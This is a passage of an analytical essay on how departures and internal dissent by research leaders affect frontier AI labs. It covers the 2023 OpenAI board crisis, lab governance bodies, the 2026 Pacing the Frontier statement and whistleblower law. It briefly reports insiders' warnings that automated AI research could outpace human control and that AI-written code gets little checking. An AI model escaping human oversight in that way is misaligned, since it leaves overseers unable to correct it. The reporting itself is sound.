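In each of these cases, much else changed at the same time. OpenAI gained compute, Google reorganised, and other well-known people left both companies. Release dates are also a poor measure of what a lab can do, because a lab can make a new model without releasing it. Mills reported, for example, that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues.

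Comparing the lab with a competitor, as the economists compared subfields, would remove the effect of changes common to all labs, but the competitor may have hired the person who left. For example, two labs might both score 50 on a test and be on course to reach 62 a year later. If a researcher's move from one to the other lowers the first lab's later score by 2 points and raises the second's by 2, the comparison will show a gap of 4 points, twice what the first lab lost.

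| | Start | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that lost the researcher | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Lab that hired the researcher | 50 | 64 | +14 |
| Both together | 100 | 124 | +24 |

The first lab lost 2 points because of the move and its rival gained 2, so their combined score was the same as it would have been without the move. A before-and-after comparison misses the first lab's loss because its score still rose by 10. A comparison with the rival overstates the loss as 4 points because it also counts the rival's gain. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by removing comparison subfields that overlapped with a dead scientist's. Frontier AI has only a handful of labs, and they constantly hire from one another, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison.

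Three cases are also far too few. If a lab's progress in the year after a departure normally varies by about 30% around its trend, the average of three cases has this margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × 30% ÷ √3 ≈ 34%

A slowdown of 10% at a lab after a departure would be undetectable. Reducing the margin of error to 5% would take about 138 departures, even if all were comparable. These three departures are also not a representative sample, because people remember them for being dramatic.

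### How much of the research AI does

In late 2026, AI agents were not yet doing nearly all the research. If they were, the loss of a senior person might soon stop mattering. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, but its ratio of agent to human workdays measures effort rather than progress. Its agents often needed human help with longer tasks, and people still set the research priorities.

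Google has been less specific. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini products, told Mills that many employees were relying on Argon for "their hardest coding and research problems". That indicates wide use, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Brin had pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, so Google evidently wants agents to do more of its coding and research.

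The published figures cover work that agents can finish, but the researchers who left mainly decided what to work on. How automation changes the effect of losing them depends on how good agents become at making that decision. While agents are poor at it, a lab that loses someone with excellent judgement may waste more resources than it would have in 2023, because thousands of agents can pursue a bad idea very quickly. If agents become better than people at choosing experiments, the loss would barely slow the lab, and a shortage of chips could slow it much more.

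### What data would settle the question

The labs already have most of the data needed to test whether departures slow capability work. A useful measure, tracked monthly, would be how much compute a lab needs to train a model to a fixed score. If it needs half as much as a year earlier, its methods have improved, however many chips it has bought. A lab could compare that figure over several years for teams that lost a leader and teams that didn't. It would also need to record when each important idea first appeared and who proposed it, or it would credit a new leader with the old one's work.

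Departures for reasons unrelated to the research would be especially informative, since they are the closest equivalent to the sudden deaths studied in biology. Greg Yang's illness at xAI is an example, but other founders left both before and after he stepped back, so his case alone is very weak evidence. Visa refusals and family moves could provide more examples if labs pooled their records.

Waiting periods could make it possible to measure a lab's loss separately from its rival's gain. When a contract makes a researcher wait a year before joining a competitor, the old lab loses that person a year before the new one benefits. A slowdown at the old lab during that year would suggest that it had lost knowledge, and a later acceleration at the new lab would suggest that the knowledge had moved there. To make this comparison, an outside researcher would need training records from both labs,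 which have strong commercial reasons not to share them.

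## What a research leader who disagrees can do

A research leader who disagrees with a lab usually wants to change its plans, and resigning is only one way to try. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two main responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving it, as a customer does by switching brands. Voice means trying to change it from inside by arguing, appealing or voting. Jerry Tworek tried both at OpenAI, appealing for more compute and leaving after his appeals failed.

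Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's state railway ran badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. He concluded that competition had made the railway's problems worse, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries and the government covered the losses. A lab could lose its best critics in the same way if researchers who doubt its main approach can easily raise money elsewhere, leaving mostly believers to discuss it.

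But Hirschman also thought that managers listen more carefully to someone who can leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a researcher would cost a lab 20 units of value and that giving the researcher the compute they want would cost 6. The lab should agree if:

(chance of leaving if refused − chance of leaving if granted) × 20 > 6

| The researcher's position | Leaves if refused | Leaves if granted | Expected loss avoided | Should the lab agree? |
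|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has few other options | 10% | 5% | 1 | No |
| Has a good offer but would rather stay | 60% | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| Wants to run a company | 80% | 70% | 2 | No |

A researcher who wants to run a company may sincerely threaten to leave and still have little influence, because the lab expects to lose them anyway. DeepMind seems to have been in this position with Anna Goldie, who turned down its offer of more compute. Plentiful venture funding therefore makes a threat to leave more believable, but it also makes concessions less likely to persuade the researcher to stay.

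A threat from one person is also much weaker than a threat from nearly everyone, as OpenAI's board found out in November 2023.

### The OpenAI board crisis

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its six members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever, the chief scientist, could therefore vote on whether to keep his own boss, which research leaders can rarely do.

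Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, but it wasn't feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them his 52-page memo in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

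Part of Sutskever's memo concerned control over research. He accused Altman of pitting Jakub Pachocki against him, and testified that Altman had told the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. In the memo he also faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he didn't know Amodei's exact conditions, but thought Altman should have rejected them outright. If his account is right, Amodei bargained hard for control before he left to found Anthropic.

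The crisis took less than a week:

1. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company, and so did three senior researchers, including Pachocki. Mira Murati became interim chief executive.
2. Over the weekend, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, while the other directors were more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.
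3. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them.
4. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
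5. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman came back, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

Sutskever had real formal power, because the three independent directors were only half of the board and could not have formed a majority without him. But the board's legal right to dismiss Altman gave it no way to keep the staff, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

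Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Changing jobs usually means leaving colleagues and projects behind, but here almost the whole company could move together under the same leader. Each signature also made it safer for the next employee to sign. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk.

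Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that these were not extreme enough. A board willing to let the company collapse could have held out longer. Sutskever wasn't willing, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) notes that he voted to reinstate Altman after having voted to remove him.

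The board might have done better with more preparation. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had relied heavily on Murati for evidence and had not checked it with the people it concerned, because "it didn't occur to me". His memo suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and others, but he didn't know whether they had. The board then told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid, so employees had little reason to take its side. This one case doesn't show whether staff would have accepted a dismissal backed by published evidence.

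It is also unclear how much of this dispute was about research direction. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, written at the time, Willison (2023) recommended reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel that supported the theory of a deep split between fast commercial release and cautious safety research. Sutskever's testimony was mostly about honesty and management. At the trial in May 2026, he connected these concerns only loosely to research direction, saying that Altman had behaved in a way "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among those goals.

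Murati partly supported him. In video testimony reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she said that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Yet she also signed the employees' letter in 2023, so the two executives who had done most to document the complaints both ended up asking for Altman's return.

Sutskever lost his board seat and most of his influence but kept a stake in OpenAI that he testified was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. Asked under oath why he left in 2024, he said he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and mentioned neither Altman nor safety. Pachocki had resigned in support of Altman and came back with him. Six months later he had Sutskever's job, but not a board seat.

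### Who could hear a dissenter today

Someone in Sutskever's position now could go to several bodies, none of which has the job of settling arguments about research.

| Lab | Main bodies | What they can do | Main limit for a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group, Mission Advisory Council | The committee can delay a model's release; the advisory group makes recommendations to executives | They deal with safety, not the division of compute |
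| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, board, safety and risk committee | The trust elects and removes four of seven directors | The trust's detailed rules are secret |
| Google | Alphabet's board, DeepMind's internal safety councils | The councils review projects for ethics and safety | Company executives run the councils |
| Meta | Board of directors | It can advise and question the chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg controls who sits on it |

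None of these bodies is publicly known to have overruled management on which research to fund. This is weak evidence that none has, since a lab would have little reason to announce it. But a board that can dismiss a chief executive is poorly suited to arguing over a few per cent of the compute, and bodies with narrower powers mostly examine finished models.

At OpenAI, the committee that can delay releases is made up of directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since 2024 and is well able to follow a technical dispute. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of company staff. OpenAI had already dismissed Korbak and colleagues when they wrote their October 2026 letter, which they addressed to all three OpenAI bodies because those bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety".

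Even a director may know little about how safety reviews work in practice. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member when he wrote a memo accusing Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, needed approval from a deployment safety board. In his deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

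Anthropic has the most elaborate structure. Its trust holds a special class of stock with no economic value and uses it to elect directors. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it had designed the arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in its success. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that Stubbs was the trust's first physicist and that one seat was vacant. None of the trustees has run an AI lab, so a dissenting researcher would have to explain the technical question as well as the disagreement.

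Accounts differ on how much the trustees can do besides electing directors. Kahn described them as advising Anthropic's leaders on major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trustees can block important decisions under provisions that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Both accounts may be right, but a researcher can't plan an appeal around undisclosed provisions.

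Anthropic's founders have considerable voting power. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing for its share listing, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) adds that a majority of the founders can cast those votes as a bloc. If they can't form a majority, their shares follow the ordinary shareholders' vote. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is a co-founder, so he would presumably need only three allies to control the bloc. No chief scientist at OpenAI, Google or Meta has similar power, though Kaplan could use the votes to choose directors but not to fund a project.

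Anthropic's employees have a formal vote too, in one narrow case. The trust designates one of its four directors, and the vote concerns only that seat. If the trust wants to appoint that director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and pass the decision to the staff. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Such a vote might protect a dissenter whom the staff admired, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive and overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave.

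Before the listing, a board vacancy also mattered a good deal because it left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive could break a tied vote, so Dario Amodei would have decided any matter on which the trust's three directors all opposed the other three.

The share listing has given Anthropic's leaders many more investors to satisfy. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic in late November as a public company worth $1 trillion that was losing allies who had helped to build it. Like Discovery Loop, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so investors can't successfully sue its directors for putting safety ahead of profit. However, a researcher who disagrees with the directors can't force them to put safety first.

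Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes at Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. More recently, Alex Turner told the New York City Council that he had sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal on contract terms and oversight, hoping to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Turner said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. He had taken a detailed alternative to the right person without changing the outcome, though Google may have had reasons to reject his terms that he didn't know about.

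At Meta, no one can overrule Zuckerberg on research direction, since he can outvote all the other shareholders. The company's Oversight Board rules on posts that Meta has removed or left up, not on its research. A researcher who wants to change the company's direction has to persuade Zuckerberg or someone he trusts.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

In July 2026 several research leaders took a disagreement outside their companies without resigning. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signers included Pachocki, Kaplan, Mark Chen, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

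The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down yet. They also left open who would decide to slow down, on what evidence, and how anyone would enforce the decision.

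Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the petition even though he could have proposed slower research at OpenAI in any meeting with Altman. If OpenAI slowed down alone, its competitors would probably overtake it, and the world would be little safer. The signatories have a good deal of influence inside their own labs, but what they wanted depended on labs they don't control.

The number of signatories varied widely between companies. When the total stood at 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 331 at OpenAI, 192 at Google and 63 at Meta, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese article republished from a technology newsletter. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the total, and about one in four of the company's employees had signed. Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, an increase of 63, which is hard to reconcile with a total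 that had risen by only 37.

About 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously after proving where they worked, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the statement. Some may just have wanted privacy, but employees might be much more reluctant to sign a statement that their employer opposed.

Zhao came closest to that situation. On the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg published an article in the Wall Street Journal called *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. 虎嗅网 reports that Zuckerberg was puzzled that so many people building AI talk about doom, and that he thought it dangerous to believe that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Zhao wrote in his comment on the statement that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, and Summer Yue, its director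 of alignment and risk, also signed. Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7.

The contrast between Zhao and Zuckerberg is real but smaller than it looks, because Zhao commented in a personal capacity and a person could want tools for pacing AI and also oppose concentrated control of it. There is no public sign that Meta changed its research plans or punished him because he signed. His signature shows that a chief scientist at Meta can publicly contradict the chief executive on AI risk, but not that he could change how Zuckerberg spends the company's compute.

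Critics saw self-interest in the statement. 虎嗅网 quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who noted that the statement came just as Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had topped a ranking and open models were catching up. The commenter asked whether the leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. A think-tank scholar said the companies were free to slow themselves down, but that it was intolerable to ask the government to impose global limits on the whole industry.

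The suspicion is reasonable. Many signatories own shares in companies that would benefit if a common speed limit preserved their lead, and a company can endorse a future mechanism without giving up anything now. But self-interest explains some signatures better than others. Zhao's employer, Meta, was behind the leaders in July, so a limit that preserved their lead would have hurt it. John Schulman also works for a smaller competitor, Thinking Machines, where he is chief scientist. He wrote that he would like labs to begin designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That would test the labs' sincerity with less effort than an international agreement would.

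### Speaking after leaving

A research leader can voice disagreement by leaving if they are free to explain why. OpenAI used to discourage this financially. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them from mentioning it. Someone whose savings were mostly in OpenAI shares could lose millions of dollars by refusing to stay silent.

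Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the provision, removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from those terms unless the promise had been mutual. This mattered to people who disagreed about priorities, because they no longer had to allege a crime or a danger to speak safely. They still had to protect confidential information, which would normally include compute budgets and unpublished results.

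The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept criticism, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

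Jacob Coxon has had the largest audience of anyone to leave a lab since then. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same legislation.

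On 5 October Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing. Some coverage grouped him with whistleblowers, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Coxon testified voluntarily, while Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared under subpoena. He said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. According to Stan's report of the hearing, Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

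The claim about code is a detail that an insider can add and an auditor could test. Otherwise, the published accounts contain a forecast and a description of company culture, not evidence that Anthropic had broken a law, so "whistleblower" is a loose description of Coxon. He also didn't claim to have lost a fight over research priorities, and he was not a research leader. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) described him as an engineer who was little known before he resigned.

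His case suggests that rank matters less outside a company than inside it. Days after he resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. How much he influenced them is less clear, since Amodei had signed the pacing statement in July and Altman had already suggested that a slower pace might be necessary. By the time of the hearing, Izaguirre wrote, Congress had still not acted, and the agreement President Trump had signed with companies relied on voluntary steps.

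OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear at the hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). When Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that neither 1% nor 20% would be "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did not attend despite being subpoenaed.

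### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act on it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly brief their directors on the reports it receives.

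SB 53 defines its terms narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A head of safety systems would probably qualify, but a vice-president who develops learning algorithms might not. The listed recipients of disclosures don't include journalists or outside evaluators, so researchers like those OpenAI dismissed in October could not rely on the law to protect an unauthorised conversation with an evaluator such as METR.

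The European Union's broader whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example when the public is in imminent danger. But most research leaders at the frontier labs work in California or London. Britain is outside the EU and has its own law, which can protect people who report a danger to someone's health or safety.

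US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Congress appears not to have passed it. A different federal law could weaken existing protection. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, though its effect on SB 53 would depend on its wording. In New York City, Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays after they report a violation.

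| Protection | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover a disagreement about priorities alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revised exit terms | In use since May 2024 | Yes, for public criticism that reveals nothing confidential |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| EU directive, as applied to the AI Act | In force | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Apparently not passed | No |
| New York City proposal | Under consideration in October | No |

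Most arguments about research, including Tworek's, fall outside these laws. If he had told California's attorney general that OpenAI gave too little compute to continual learning, he would have reported neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation. Yann LeCun would have had no better case against Meta's commitment to language models. This limit is probably sensible, because courts are badly placed to judge which architecture a company should test. Even when the law protects someone from dismissal, it doesn't require the lab to give them compute.

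SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In 2023, before any such law existed, OpenAI publicly announced that it would give 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team. If a lab put a similar promise in its framework today and then broke it, an employee whose job was to manage catastrophic risks could report a violation. However, labs write and can revise their own frameworks, and the law doesn't require them to promise any particular share of compute.
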